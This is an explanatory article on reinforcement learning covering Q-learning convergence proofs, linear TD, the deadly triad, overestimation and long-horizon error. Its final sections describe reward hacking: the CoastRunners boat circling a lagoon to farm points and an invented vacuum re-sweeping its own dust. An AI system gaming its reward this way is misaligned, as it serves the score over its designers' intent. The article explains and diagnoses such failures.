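Under these assumptions, the estimates converge to *Q*\* with probability 1. The fixed policy can be very bad, provided that it tries every action. The theorem also places no restriction on which actions are rewarded. If the vacuum cleaner can get reward by emptying its bin and sweeping up the same dust again, its estimate for doing so converges just as reliably as its estimate for cleaning the kitchen.

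Checking the proofs by machine made sense because published convergence proofs have contained errors. Zhang, who describes such proofs as delicate, gives several examples. An erratum to a 2012 paper on off-policy actor-critic methods withdrew one of its main results, and the second edition of a standard textbook repaired a major gap in the first edition. His machine-checked proof is roughly 10,000 lines long, and about 1,000 of those lines establish a single formula for an average that a person would write down immediately.

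### How the proof works

The proof separates each update into its average and its noise. On average, the estimate for a pair moves towards the value that a Bellman sweep would give it, at a speed proportional to the share of time the agent spends on that pair. If the rarest pair takes up a share μ of the agent's time, an average update with step size 1 multiplies the largest error by at most

$$1 - \mu(1-\gamma)$$

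With γ = 0.9 and μ = 1%, this factor is 0.999, compared with 0.9 for a full sweep, so learning is still a contraction but a much weaker one.

Zhang next needs a measure of total error that decreases, on average, with each update. The largest error does not vary smoothly when a different entry becomes the largest, so he replaces it with the *p*-norm, which is smooth and gets closer to the largest error as *p* grows, and takes half its square. With 100 state-action pairs and a factor of 0.999, the argument works once *p* is above about 4,600. The agent never computes this quantity, so a large *p* adds no computation.

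Call the resulting measure *z*. If the transitions were independent of each other, it would satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[z_{t+1} \mid \text{past}] \le (1 - c\,\alpha_t)\,z_t + C\alpha_t^2$$

for some positive constants *c* and *C*. The term with *c* shrinks the error and the term with *C* adds noise. Because the steps add up to infinity, the shrinking never runs out, and because their squares have a finite sum, the total added noise is finite. A theorem that Robbins and David Siegmund published in 1971 then shows that *z* goes to 0 with probability 1.

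Transitions in a single run are not independent, since a robot that is in the kitchen now will probably be in or near it on the next step. To handle this, Zhang chooses a sequence of anchor times and treats each block of updates between consecutive anchors as one large update. If a block is long enough, the state at its start has little influence on most of it, so the block behaves almost like an independent sample.

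The lower limit of 2/3 on ν comes from these blocks. The steps in a block must add up to at least some multiple of the square root of the current step size, to keep the leftover dependence small, and the squares of these block totals must have a finite sum. Both conditions can hold only if ν is above 2/3. Zhang calls the limit an artifact of his technique, and his theorem for independent samples holds for any step sizes that meet the Robbins–Monro conditions.

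Assuming a fixed policy is a more serious restriction. Most Q-learning agents favour the action with the highest current estimate, so their policy changes with every update. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) proves convergence of the average squared error for one such changing policy without visit counters. The agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise uses a softmax function, which smoothly favours actions with higher estimates. The proof needs this smoothness, which the usual rule of always taking the action with the highest estimate lacks. Nobody has yet checked this result by machine.

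### A check on a 5×5 grid

On a small task, we can compute the true values and see how close Q-learning gets. In Jueng's grid, the agent starts in the top left corner and the goal is in the bottom right, eight steps away. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and falling into a pit gives −10, and both end the episode. Every other move gives −0.1, including an attempt to walk into a wall or off the grid, which leaves the agent in place. With γ = 0.95, value iteration gives a true value of 6.38 for the starting cell. This is the discounted goal reward, 10 × 0.95⁷, or 6.98, minus about 0.60 for the discounted penalties on the first seven steps.

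In Jueng's ten runs of 50,000 episodes, the agent used a step size of 1/*n*<sup>0.75</sup> on the *n*th visit to a state-action pair. On average, it learned an optimal action in 98.5% of the grid's 20 non-terminal states. That is about three mistakes in 200 checks across the ten runs, with no more than one in any run. When several actions tied for best, Jueng counted any of them as correct.

The value estimates were less accurate than the choice of actions. In each run, Jueng found the state where the highest estimate was furthest from the true value. This largest error averaged 0.34, about 5% of the value of the starting cell. Like the wrong actions, the errors were concentrated in rarely visited states. To behave well, an agent only needs to rank the actions correctly, and it can do so long before its value estimates are accurate.

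This check is closer to the early theorems and does not directly test Zhang's, because Jueng's agent changed its policy as it learned, used visit counters and learned in episodes. The step sizes meet both Robbins–Monro conditions, so the remaining error comes from limited training and should disappear with enough of it.

In shorter experiments on the same grid, with 600 episodes each, the agent found the best route with constant step sizes of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.9. This is consistent with the theory, because the grid has no random transitions or rewards and so no noise for smaller steps to average out. The agent also found the best route when it chose every action at random, as expected of an off-policy method.

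### How long convergence takes

A guarantee about the limit is of little use if it takes a trillion steps to get close. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an estimate of how many transitions Q-learning needs from a single run to bring its largest error below *e*. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a start-up cost, the number is

$$\frac{1}{\mu\,(1-\gamma)^4\,e^2}$$

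where μ is again the share of time that the agent spends on the rarest state-action pair. Halving the error takes four times as much data. If an agent visits 100 pairs equally often, μ is 1%, but if it visits one of them only 0.1% of the time, the bound is ten times larger. This matches where the errors were in Jueng's grid.

The discount factor has the largest effect. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by 10,000, but multiplies the number of exact sweeps by only about ten. *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2026) cites a lower bound by Gen Li and colleagues with the same fourth power, so standard Q-learning really is this slow on some tasks. Modified versions that reduce the variance of the updates depend less steeply on the discount factor. The paper's own contribution is a smaller start-up term, which is added to the main term and depends on how long the agent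 takes to reach particular state-action pairs.

The step size also affects the speed. For steps of 1/*n*<sup>0.75</sup>, the best earlier guarantee for a single run was that the squared error falls roughly as *n*<sup>−0.125</sup>. In their 2026 paper on convergence rates, Liu and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for the same algorithm, roughly *n*<sup>−0.5</sup>. A hundredfold reduction in squared error would take about 10<sup>16</sup> times as many updates under the old guarantee and about 10,000 times as many under the new one.

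Their results also show why steps of 1/*n* can be a poor choice, even though such steps satisfy both Robbins–Monro conditions. If an average update multiplies the error by 0.999, the squared error is guaranteed to shrink only at a rate of about *n*<sup>−0.002</sup>. Steps of 500/*n* would bring that rate close to *n*<sup>−1</sup>, but they exceed 1 for the first 499 updates, so the estimates would overshoot their targets at first.

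Some agents maximise their average reward per step instead of a discounted return. The contraction argument then fails because there is no γ to shrink the error. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving ε^{-2} Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle*, prove that the amount of data needed still grows only with 1/*e*² if the agent can reach the relevant states. They modify the sampling so that the system stays in its current state with a fixed probability. *O(1/n) Convergence Rate for RVI Q-Learning* (2026) studies another average-reward method, which updates every state-action pair in each round. After *n* rounds, the expected square of the remaining mismatch in the Bellman equation is at most a constant divided by *n*. Earlier analysis had bounded the expected mismatch itself only at about *n*<sup>−0.1</sup>.

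### Linear TD learning and its fixed point

An agent can't learn a table of values when there are more states than it could ever visit. The simplest alternative is linear function approximation. The designer describes each state by a list of numbers called features, *x*(*s*), such as the battery level and the distance to the dock. The agent learns one weight for each feature, and its value estimate is the weighted sum *w*<sup>⊤</sup>*x*(*s*). Because all states share these weights, an update in one state changes the estimates in others.

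In general, no choice of weights gives the true values exactly. Linear TD learning instead aims at the weights for which the average update is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,(r + \gamma\,w^{\top}x(s') - w^{\top}x(s))\;x(s)\,\big] = 0$$

The average is over the states that the policy visits in the long run. Researchers call the solution the TD fixed point. At this point, applying the Bellman equation for the policy to the estimates and then fitting the weights to the result by least squares leaves the estimates unchanged.

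The TD fixed point is usually not the best available fit to the true values. Suppose every state in the three-state chain has the same single feature, equal to 1, so that A, B and C must share one estimate, *w*. Their true values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the best shared estimate by least squares is their average, 0.903. The TD fixed point is where the average update is zero, which requires (0.9*w* − *w*) + (0.9*w* − *w*) + (1 − *w*) = 0, so *w* is 0.833. This is too low because the targets for A and B are the shared estimate itself, multiplied by 0.9.

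Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy showed in 1997 that the two-part operation is a contraction, as Bhandari, Russo and Singal (2018), in *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation*, recount. The distance here is the root-mean-square difference over the states that the policy visits, instead of the largest difference. This contraction gives a limit on the damage:

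$$\text{error at the TD fixed point} \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}} \times \text{error of the best fit}$$

The multiplier is 2.3 at γ = 0.9 and 7.1 at γ = 0.99. In the chain, the two errors are about 0.105 and 0.078, a ratio of only 1.35. Longer returns tighten the bound, so TD(λ) with λ = 0.9 has a multiplier of 2.4 at γ = 0.99. The bound is only relative to the best fit, which may be bad if the features cannot express the true values. The root-mean-square average also gives little weight to errors in rarely visited states.

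Zhang's second machine-checked theorem shows that the weights in linear TD converge to the TD fixed point with probability 1. It assumes the same conditions on the step sizes, an irreducible and aperiodic chain of states, and that no feature is a weighted sum of the others. The data must also come from the policy whose values the agent is estimating, because linear TD can diverge with data from another policy.

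The value estimates converge even when the features are not linearly independent. If two features are identical, for example, only the sum of their weights matters, so infinitely many pairs of weights give the same estimates. Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Almost Sure Convergence of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features*, prove that in such cases the weights approach a bounded set of TD fixed points, all of which give essentially the same values. This is useful because features from a neural network often overlap.

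### Linear Q-learning

Q-learning works badly with linear features because the Bellman optimality operator shrinks the largest error, while a least-squares fit reduces the average squared error and can increase the largest one. Suppose two states have a true value of 0 and share a single feature, which is 1 in one state and 2 in the other. Applying the operator once with γ = 0.9 reduces the largest error from 1 to 0.9 and gives an estimate of 0.9 in both states. If both states count equally in the fit, the best weight is 0.54, which gives estimates of 0.54 and 1.08, so the largest error has grown from 1 to 1.08 overall.

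Convergence to a single point is still possible under extra conditions. Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008) prove it in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* for an agent that follows a fixed policy while learning. The features of the actions this policy chooses must resemble those of the actions chosen by every greedy policy the agent might come to prefer, and the resemblance must be closer when γ is larger. They call this condition quite restrictive. If the features have the same overall size for all actions, it can hold only when γ is below about 0.71, which means the agent looks three or four steps ahead.

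Without such conditions, the best general result is that the weights stay bounded. Sean Meyn proved this in 2024 for an agent with the smooth exploration rule described above, adjusted so that the policy does not become too sensitive when the weights are large. In *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, Liu and colleagues added a rate at which the average squared size of the weights falls towards a fixed limit. Their result applies to the standard algorithm without the usual stabilising modifications, but it requires a small enough exploration probability and small initial step sizes. The limit depends on the number of states and actions, γ, and the sizes of the rewards and features.

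A second paper explains why the proof stops at a set. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, compare two inequalities for a measure of size *z*. For Q-learning with a table, the disturbance in each update is proportional to α², so it becomes negligible next to the shrinking term, which is proportional to α. For linear Q-learning, the available bound has both terms proportional to α:

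$$\mathbb{E}[z_{t+1} \mid \text{past}] \le (1 - c\,\alpha_t)\,z_t + C\alpha_t$$

The two terms balance when *z* is *C*/*c*, and smaller steps do not change that level. This inequality and the Robbins–Monro conditions alone do not even guarantee boundedness. The paper constructs a process that meets both but has rare, ever larger jumps, so it eventually exceeds any bound. The proof for linear Q-learning works because no single update can cause such a large jump.

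A guarantee that the weights stay in a bounded set is much weaker than the theorem for tables. The weights may keep moving within the set forever, and the estimates they produce may be far from the optimal values or rank the actions wrongly.

Restricting how the agent generalises can restore convergence. Wang's 2026 design replaces the least-squares fit with weighted averages. Averaging cannot increase the largest difference between two sets of estimates, so the complete update is still a contraction with one fixed point. The error relative to that point falls roughly as *n*<sup>−1/2</sup>, even when the data come from a single run of another policy. Wang applies the method to the last layer of a neural network with the other layers frozen. The fixed point is close to *Q*\* only if such averages can represent *Q*\* well, and the proof does not cover a network that changes its features as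 it learns.

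## What goes wrong with neural networks and long tasks?

A neural network shares its parameters between states, as linear function approximation does. The convergence theorems for tables do not cover shared parameters, and Bista lists the assumption that they apply to neural networks as another practical pitfall. Neural networks have learned to play video games and control robots, but their value estimates can diverge, settle too high, or become less accurate the further a state is from the reward.

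### The deadly triad

Combining function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning can make value estimates diverge, meaning they grow without limit. Sutton and Barto call these three the "deadly triad".

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) explains the problem with a small example that John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published in 1997. State 1 leads to state 2 and every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. The agent has a single weight, *w*, and its estimates are *w* for state 1 and 2*w* for state 2. Both estimates would be exactly right if *w* were 0.

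Suppose the agent updates only state 1. The one-step TD update is then

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(0 + \gamma \cdot 2w - w) = [\,1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)\,]\,w$$

With γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies *w* by 1.08. If *w* starts at 1, the target for state 1 is 1.8, so *w* rises to 1.08. But this also raises the estimate for state 2 to 2.16, which raises the target to 1.94. The target rises faster than the estimate for state 1, so the estimate never catches up. After 100 updates *w* is about 2,200, and after 200 it is about 4.8 million. A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it, and the weight diverges whenever γ is above 0.5.

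Updates in state 2 would shrink *w*. In the version in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), state 2 leads back to itself, so its target is 0.9 × 2*w*, which is smaller in size than its estimate of 2*w*. Each update there shrinks *w* by 4%, so about two of them cancel one update in state 1. An agent that learned from its own policy would make far more than two for each one in state 1, because it would stay in state 2 for the rest of the run. If an agent updated both states equally often, *w* would still diverge. The lecture note uses γ = 0.99, and with that value about 25 updates in state 2 are needed to cancel one in state 1.

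According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, any two of the three ingredients are safe together. The example fits this rule. If each state had its own entry in a table, updating state 1 would not change the estimate for state 2, so the target would stay fixed. If the agent used complete returns instead of bootstrapping, the target would be 0 and *w* would shrink by 10% per update. The rule is less reliable for neural networks because, as van Hasselt and colleagues point out, TD updates on a network's parameters are not a formal contraction.

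Leemon Baird had built a similar example for Q-learning in 1995, with five outer states that all lead to one inner state. The survey contrasts it with Gerald Tesauro's successful backgammon program, TD-Gammon, which also used bootstrapping and a neural network but evaluated the same policy that generated its games. Baird also proposed a fix that adjusts the parameters to directly reduce the mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation. This method is guaranteed to converge, but to a different solution from TD learning.

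### Estimates on 57 Atari games

The deep Q-network (DQN), which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues introduced in 2013, combines all three ingredients. It trains a neural network with one-step Q-learning on transitions drawn from a memory of past play, a technique called experience replay. The data therefore come from a mixture of older policies. DQN learned to play many Atari video games, even though this combination can cause divergence.

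To find out why, van Hasselt and colleagues varied four parts of the agent: the bootstrap target, the number of steps before bootstrapping, the size of the network, and how strongly the replay favoured transitions with large TD errors. They ran each of the 336 resulting settings three times on each of 57 games, for a total of about 57,000 runs. They limited each reward to between −1 and 1 and used γ = 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 in magnitude. Any estimate beyond that bound had to be wrong, and they called such cases soft divergence.

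Estimates exceeded the bound in 61% of the plain Q-learning runs. They often grew quickly to over a million, then typically fell back below 100. They did not grow without limit in any run. When the researchers added one more learnable parameter to the two-state example, the estimates likewise appeared to diverge at first, then returned to 0.

These experiments are from 2018 and cover one family of agents, each trained for only about 20 million frames. They show that unlimited divergence was rare for such agents, but they don't guarantee the same for other networks or tasks.

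### Why the maximum overestimates

The upward bias from Q-learning's maximum is a separate problem, and a simple case shows how large it can be. Suppose two actions both have a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two is not. It equals their average plus half the distance between them:

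$$\mathbb{E}[\max(X_1, X_2)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|X_1 - X_2| = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.56$$

With ten such actions, the expected maximum is 1.54.

Bootstrapping carries this overestimate back to earlier states, where the next maximum adds to it. Suppose a task never ends, has two actions in every state and always gives a reward of 0, and fitting the network adds errors like these to every estimate. The average estimate settles at 0.56γ / (1 − γ), which is 5.1 at γ = 0.9 and 56 at γ = 0.99, although every true value is 0. Real errors are less regular, but the calculation shows why a small bias can become large when the agent looks far ahead. Shrinking step sizes average out the noise when the estimates are stored in a table, but a network with limited capacity or data can keep making errors, so its overestimates can persist.

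An agent that collects its own data can correct some of this. It tries the overrated action, gets less reward than it predicted, and lowers its estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed dataset and cannot test its estimates this way. The maximum may pick an action that the dataset never shows, and then no data can correct that action's value (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *GTRL*). Offline methods therefore usually keep the policy close to the actions in the data, make the estimates deliberately cautious, or approximate the maximum using only actions in the data.

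### Target networks, double Q-learning and longer returns

A target network is a copy of the value network that the agent uses to compute its training targets and refreshes only occasionally. In the Atari experiments, agents with a target network refreshed it every 2,500 steps. Between refreshes, updates to the main network cannot change the targets it is trained on.

A target network slows the divergence in the two-state example but does not prevent it. If the agent refreshes the target network every 100 updates, *w* approaches 1.8 times its old value before the next refresh, which then raises the target by the same factor. The weight grows by about 80% per 100 updates instead of 2,200-fold. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* describes a provably stable version of linear Q-learning, but that version combines a target network with truncation, which limits the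 size of the estimates.

Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, reduces overestimation by using one set of estimates to choose the best action and another to evaluate it:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\,Q'\big(s',\ \arg\max_{a} Q(s',a)\big)$$

In the example with two actions, if the errors in *Q* and *Q′* are independent, the expected value of the chosen action is 0 instead of 0.56. With DQN, *Q* is the current network and *Q′* is the target network. The target network is an older copy of the current one, so their errors are not independent and some overestimation can remain.

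This version changes two things, so van Hasselt and colleagues also tested the reverse, where the target network chooses the action and the current network evaluates it. This should reduce overestimation without the benefit of a separate network for the targets. The rate of soft divergence fell from 61% to 33%. The two methods that evaluated actions with the target network were the most stable, and ordinary double Q-learning exceeded the bound in about 10% of runs.

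Plain Q-learning also exceeded the bound much less often with longer returns, in 21% of runs with ten-step targets compared with 94% with one-step targets. The two-state example helps explain why. If state 2 leads back to itself, a ten-step target for state 1 is 0.9¹⁰ × 2*w*, or about 0.70*w*. This is smaller than the current estimate, so *w* shrinks towards 0 even though the agent never updates state 2.

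The rate for plain Q-learning rose from 53% with small networks to 67% with larger ones. The researchers had expected larger networks to be more stable, because a flexible network behaves more like a table. The rate also rose, from 52% to 77%, when replay strongly favoured large TD errors, which moved the data further from what the policy would produce. The same change raised the rate for double Q-learning from 2% to 23%, so neither repair removes the problem entirely.

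Staying within the bound correlated with better scores across runs. However, some agents with estimates of around 1,000 still played reasonably well, probably because the estimates ranked the actions in roughly the right order. The best setting used plain Q-learning with ten-step returns, a large network and uniform replay.

### How errors build up over long tasks

Even when estimates stay within a plausible range, each bootstrapped target includes any error in the next state's estimate. If every update introduces an error of up to *e*, the total can reach *e* / (1 − γ). With targets that cover *h* steps, the maximum is *e* / (1 − γ<sup>*h*</sup>), as *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) explains. At γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 100 for one-step targets and about 10 for ten-step targets.

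Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested this on a task they call combination-lock. The lock has a row of states, each with two actions. The correct action moves the agent one state forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start, so the agent has to learn the correct action in every state. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, with no discounting.

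The researchers trained DQN with one-step and 64-step targets on locks with between 256 and 4,096 states. Both targets have the same optimal action values, but on the longest lock, information about the goal has to pass through about 4,096 one-step updates or 64 longer ones. To compare the two fairly, the researchers prepared one dataset that covered single transitions evenly and another that covered 64-step segments evenly. They trained both agents on each dataset and kept each agent's better result.

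As the locks grew longer, the one-step agent's success fell faster than the other agent's. The two agents had similar TD errors, but the one-step agent's value estimates were much further from the true values. The errors in its estimates also increased with distance from the goal, as expected if they were accumulating.

A developer who watches only the TD errors can miss this, because the agents' TD errors can be similar. A TD error measures only the gap between an estimate and its own target. Suppose every estimate is 0.01 above its target. On the longest lock, the one-step estimate at the start is about 41 too high, because 4,096 gaps have added up, while the 64-step estimate is only 0.64 too high. If the gaps were random and independent, they would partly cancel, but the typical error would still be 0.64 for the one-step estimate and 0.08 for the 64-step estimate.

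Errors in the value estimates matter most near the start, where the two actions have almost the same value. In the first of 4,096 states, the correct action leads to a return of about −4,095 and the wrong one to about −4,096, because a mistake there adds only one step. An error that raised both estimates equally wouldn't change which action looks better, but the two targets depend on different next states, so their errors can differ. Even a small difference can make the wrong action look better.

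Park and colleagues found that larger networks, lower learning rates and slower updates of the target network helped little or not at all. They concede that some untested combination might work, and claim only that one-step learning scales badly with task length.

### Does more data help?

The same researchers then tested whether enough data would overcome the problem. They generated datasets of 1 million to 1 billion transitions for four simulated robot tasks: moving eight cubes, guiding a humanoid through a giant maze, and solving one puzzle with 20 buttons and another with 24. An agent had to learn from the fixed dataset how to reach any requested state, and its reward depended only on whether it had reached that state.

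None of four standard methods solved all the tasks, even with a billion transitions. All four failed completely with the eight cubes, and their success rates on the other tasks often leveled off well below 100%. The researchers tried nine kinds of changes, including making the network up to 35 times larger, at 591 million parameters, but none helped consistently. The data probably didn't cause the failures, because the same methods did well on versions with two cubes or 16 buttons when trained on data from the same scripts.

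Replacing one-step targets with *n*-step targets substantially improved results on many tasks, with the same network and training objective. But errors in the value estimates can't explain all the failures, because one of the four standard methods only imitated the actions in the data, without using value estimates, and it also failed. The cube task also required splitting the policy into one part that chose a nearby subgoal and another that reached it. The researchers' own method, SHARSA, shortens the horizon for both the values and the policy. It was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, though it did not master them.

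An *n*-step target still needs one update for every *n* steps. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, proposed joining two halves of a route instead. If the best route from *s* to a goal *g* takes *d* steps, its value is γ<sup>*d*</sup>, so the values of two consecutive segments multiply:

$$V^*(s,g) \ge V^*(s,w)\,V^*(w,g)$$

The two sides are equal when the subgoal *w* lies on a shortest route. Doubling the length in each round covers 4,096 steps in 12 rounds. Tests on three of the billion-transition datasets, leaving out the cubes, measured how often the agent reached its goal.

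| Task | One-step TD | Monte Carlo | Transitive RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid in giant maze | 3% | 79% | 79% |
| 20-button puzzle | 19% | 47% | 97% |
| 24-button puzzle | 13% | 37% | 51% |

Monte Carlo estimation, which does not bootstrap, also beat one-step TD on all three tasks. This supports the explanation that one-step TD fails because errors accumulate. Transitive RL matched the best *n*-step method without anyone having to choose *n* for each task. However, it applies only to goal-reaching tasks, and its equations assume that each action has a single possible outcome.

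### Replies and follow-ups

Shortening the horizon can discard information. Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, construct tasks in which learning from short segments cannot identify the best policy, even with unlimited data. In one, a greedy action gives a reward of 1 on every step but leads to a large penalty at the end. If the agent counts only the rewards from 11 steps and a penalty of 100 follows, the greedy policy's return appears to be 11 but is actually −89.

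The claim that this also limits *n*-step returns seems too broad. An *n*-step target normally ends with a value estimate, which can include the later penalty if the state records whether the agent was greedy. The proof applies to methods that ignore everything after the segment.

The *n*-step methods have a different weakness. Their targets depend on the actions in the data, so if those actions were bad, the target will be lower than what a better policy could achieve. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes near-optimal behaviour within short segments. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) instead trains a critic to estimate the value of a whole sequence of actions, but lets the policy choose shorter sequences. This avoids the downward bias under some conditions.

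Transitive RL has the opposite problem when outcomes are random. Chowdhury and colleagues give an example in which an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. The goal is one step from A and ten steps from B. With γ = 0.99, the true value of the action is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.99^2 + 0.99^{11}) \approx 0.938$$

Transitive RL learns a value of 0.99², or 0.980, because it joins recorded transitions as if the agent could choose the lucky one. More data does not correct this error. The method also never updates its estimate for a pair of states unless both appear in the same recorded run.

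Their fix, GTRL, adds a one-step TD target, which averages over the possible outcomes and is available for any pair of states. One-step learning is accurate over one step but unreliable over thousands, so GTRL uses it to correct individual links and still joins segments to cover long distances. The average success rate rose from 32.5% to 42.2% on mazes with random teleporters, from 9.8% to 35.2% on tasks that require joining short recorded runs, and from 55.2% to 72.7% on ten standard tasks without randomness. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) also aims to limit accumulated error, by learning the values of short segments before those of the longer segments that depend on them.

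A follow-up from October 2026 suggests that some failures on long tasks come from the policy. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, gave trained policies a series of nearby subgoals from a perfect planner. Policies trained to imitate actions towards distant goals became much worse at reaching even these nearby ones. Reinforcement learning reduced the damage but did not always remove it. A distant goal may give little information about the next action. For example, if a robot has to place three objects, up to six orders can lead to the same final arrangement. A policy trained on such goals may learn to largely ignore the goal.

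### What these errors do to behaviour

An agent with bad value estimates often just fails, as the one-step agents did on long locks. It can also pursue a state it overrates, since choosing the highest estimate favours overestimates.

Suppose the agent in the teleporter example can also take a safe route that always reaches the goal in four steps. This route has a value of 0.99⁴, or 0.961. An agent that used the estimate of 0.980 would choose the gamble, whose true value is 0.938, and would need 6.5 steps on average instead of four. The reward is correct and the mistake is entirely in the estimate, but someone watching might conclude that the designers had rewarded risk-taking.

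Developers can check for this by comparing the value estimate with the discounted reward the agent then collects. Over many attempts at the gamble, the average return would be 0.938, while the agent had estimated 0.980. Developers would not catch the vacuum cleaner emptying its bin to sweep up the same dust again this way, because its estimate of 26.3 matches the return it receives.

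## How can correct value estimates produce the wrong behaviour?

The vacuum cleaner that keeps sweeping up its own dust is an invented example, but OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a trained agent that did much the same in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Human players understand that they should finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

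The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep hitting the same three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Its average score was still 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than a boat could get by completing the course normally. This is specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking.

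### Why a perfect learner circles

A simplified race with invented numbers shows why better learning would not have helped. Suppose a boat in the lagoon can collect 1 point now and another every 5 steps, forever. Alternatively, it can leave and receive 10 points for finishing the race 20 steps later. With γ = 0.99, the two options are worth

$$\text{circling: } 1 + \gamma^5 + \gamma^{10} + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^5} \approx 20.4$$

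$$\text{finishing: } 10\,\gamma^{20} \approx 8.2$$

Finishing earns ten times as many points as hitting a target, but the boat can finish only once. An agent with exactly correct value estimates will therefore circle to keep hitting targets instead of finishing.

An agent with worse estimates might finish the race. The first ten points from circling have a discounted value of about 8.1, which is less than the value of finishing, so an agent whose estimates reflected only those points would leave the lagoon. Including the eleventh point raises the total to 8.7, which is enough to make the agent stay. Temporal-difference learning propagates value backwards gradually, so an agent could finish races early in training and stop finishing them as its estimates improve.

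Finishing becomes the better choice only if the designers raise its reward to about 25, since 25 × 0.99²⁰ is just above 20.4. The best policy never leaves the lagoon if the reward is below that threshold, and leaves at once if it is above. No reward makes it better to circle for a while and then finish, because the boat faces the same choice after every lap.

The threshold also depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.999, circling is worth about 200, and the finishing reward would have to exceed 204. A finishing reward of 30 is enough at γ = 0.99, but if the designer then raised γ to 0.999 to make the boat plan further ahead, it would return to the lagoon. Lowering γ reduces the threshold only until γ ≈ 0.956, where it is 12.2, because a lower γ also shrinks the value of a finish 20 steps away. A finishing reward of 10 is therefore too small at any discount factor.

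The loop also depends on the targets reappearing. If each of the three targets could be collected only once, the best policy under the same reward function would be to collect all three and then finish the race, for a return of about 9.9. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of cases from across machine learning, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) think that the agent in the real game would probably not have circled forever if the targets had been in slightly different places or the course had had no lagoon. Reading the reward function alone would therefore not have revealed the problem.

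### The same behaviour from two causes

An agent may behave in unwanted ways because it has correctly learned from a bad reward, or because it has failed to learn properly from a good one. Jueng produced both cases on his 5×5 grid by changing only the reward for falling into a pit, which he raised from −10 to +5 and then to +20. Each of the two pits is four steps from the start, and the goal is eight steps away. He trained the agent ten times in each version, for 600 episodes per run.

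We can work out by hand which route is better. With the same step penalty of 0.1 and γ = 0.95, walking to a pit with reward *R* is worth

$$-0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2) + 0.95^3 R \approx 0.857R - 0.285$$

The route to the goal is still worth 6.38. The two values are equal when *R* is 7.774, which matches the threshold Jueng found numerically.

| Pit reward | Value of the pit route | Value of the goal route | Best route | Route the agent learned |
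|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −8.86 | 6.38 | Goal | Goal |
| +5 | 4.00 | 6.38 | Goal | Pit in 10 of 10 runs |
| +20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | Pit | Pit in 10 of 10 runs |

With the pit at +5, the goal is still the best choice under the written reward. The agent didn't learn this because the pits are closer and falling into one ends the episode. Every training episode ended in a pit, so the reward at the goal never entered the agent's estimates. Jueng calls this an exploration failure and admits that he first mistook it for reward hacking. More exploration or much longer training should fix it.

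With the pit at +20, the agent has learned the best policy for a badly chosen reward. More training would only make it more reliable at reaching the pit, so the designer has to change the reward.

The threshold also shows that ranking the outcomes correctly is not enough. If the designer gave the pit 8 points and the goal 10, an agent following the best policy would still walk into the pit, because the pit is four steps closer. Without discounting, the step penalty alone would make the pit the better choice if its reward were above 9.6.

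### Finding the cause when nobody can compute the best policy

Jueng could tell the two cases apart because value iteration gives the optimal policy for such a small grid. Value iteration cannot do this for most real tasks. In his Stanford lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, Ng suggests comparing the agent with a human expert instead. His example is a simulator-trained helicopter controller that flies much worse than a human pilot. The fault could lie in the simulator, the learning algorithm or the objective.

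If the controller flies well in the simulator but badly in reality, Ng blames the simulator. Otherwise, the engineer scores the pilot's flying with the written objective. If the pilot scores better than the controller, a better policy exists and the learning algorithm failed to find it. If the controller scores at least as well as the pilot but flies worse, the objective is at fault, because it does not give better flying a higher score.

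This test gives the right answer in both of Jueng's cases. A person who walked to the goal would get a return of 6.38. That is higher than the agent's 4.00 when the pit is worth +5, but lower than its 16.86 when the pit is worth +20. In CoastRunners, the agent outscored human players, so the reward was at fault. A short script that does the task as intended would also work as the reference, if someone can write one.

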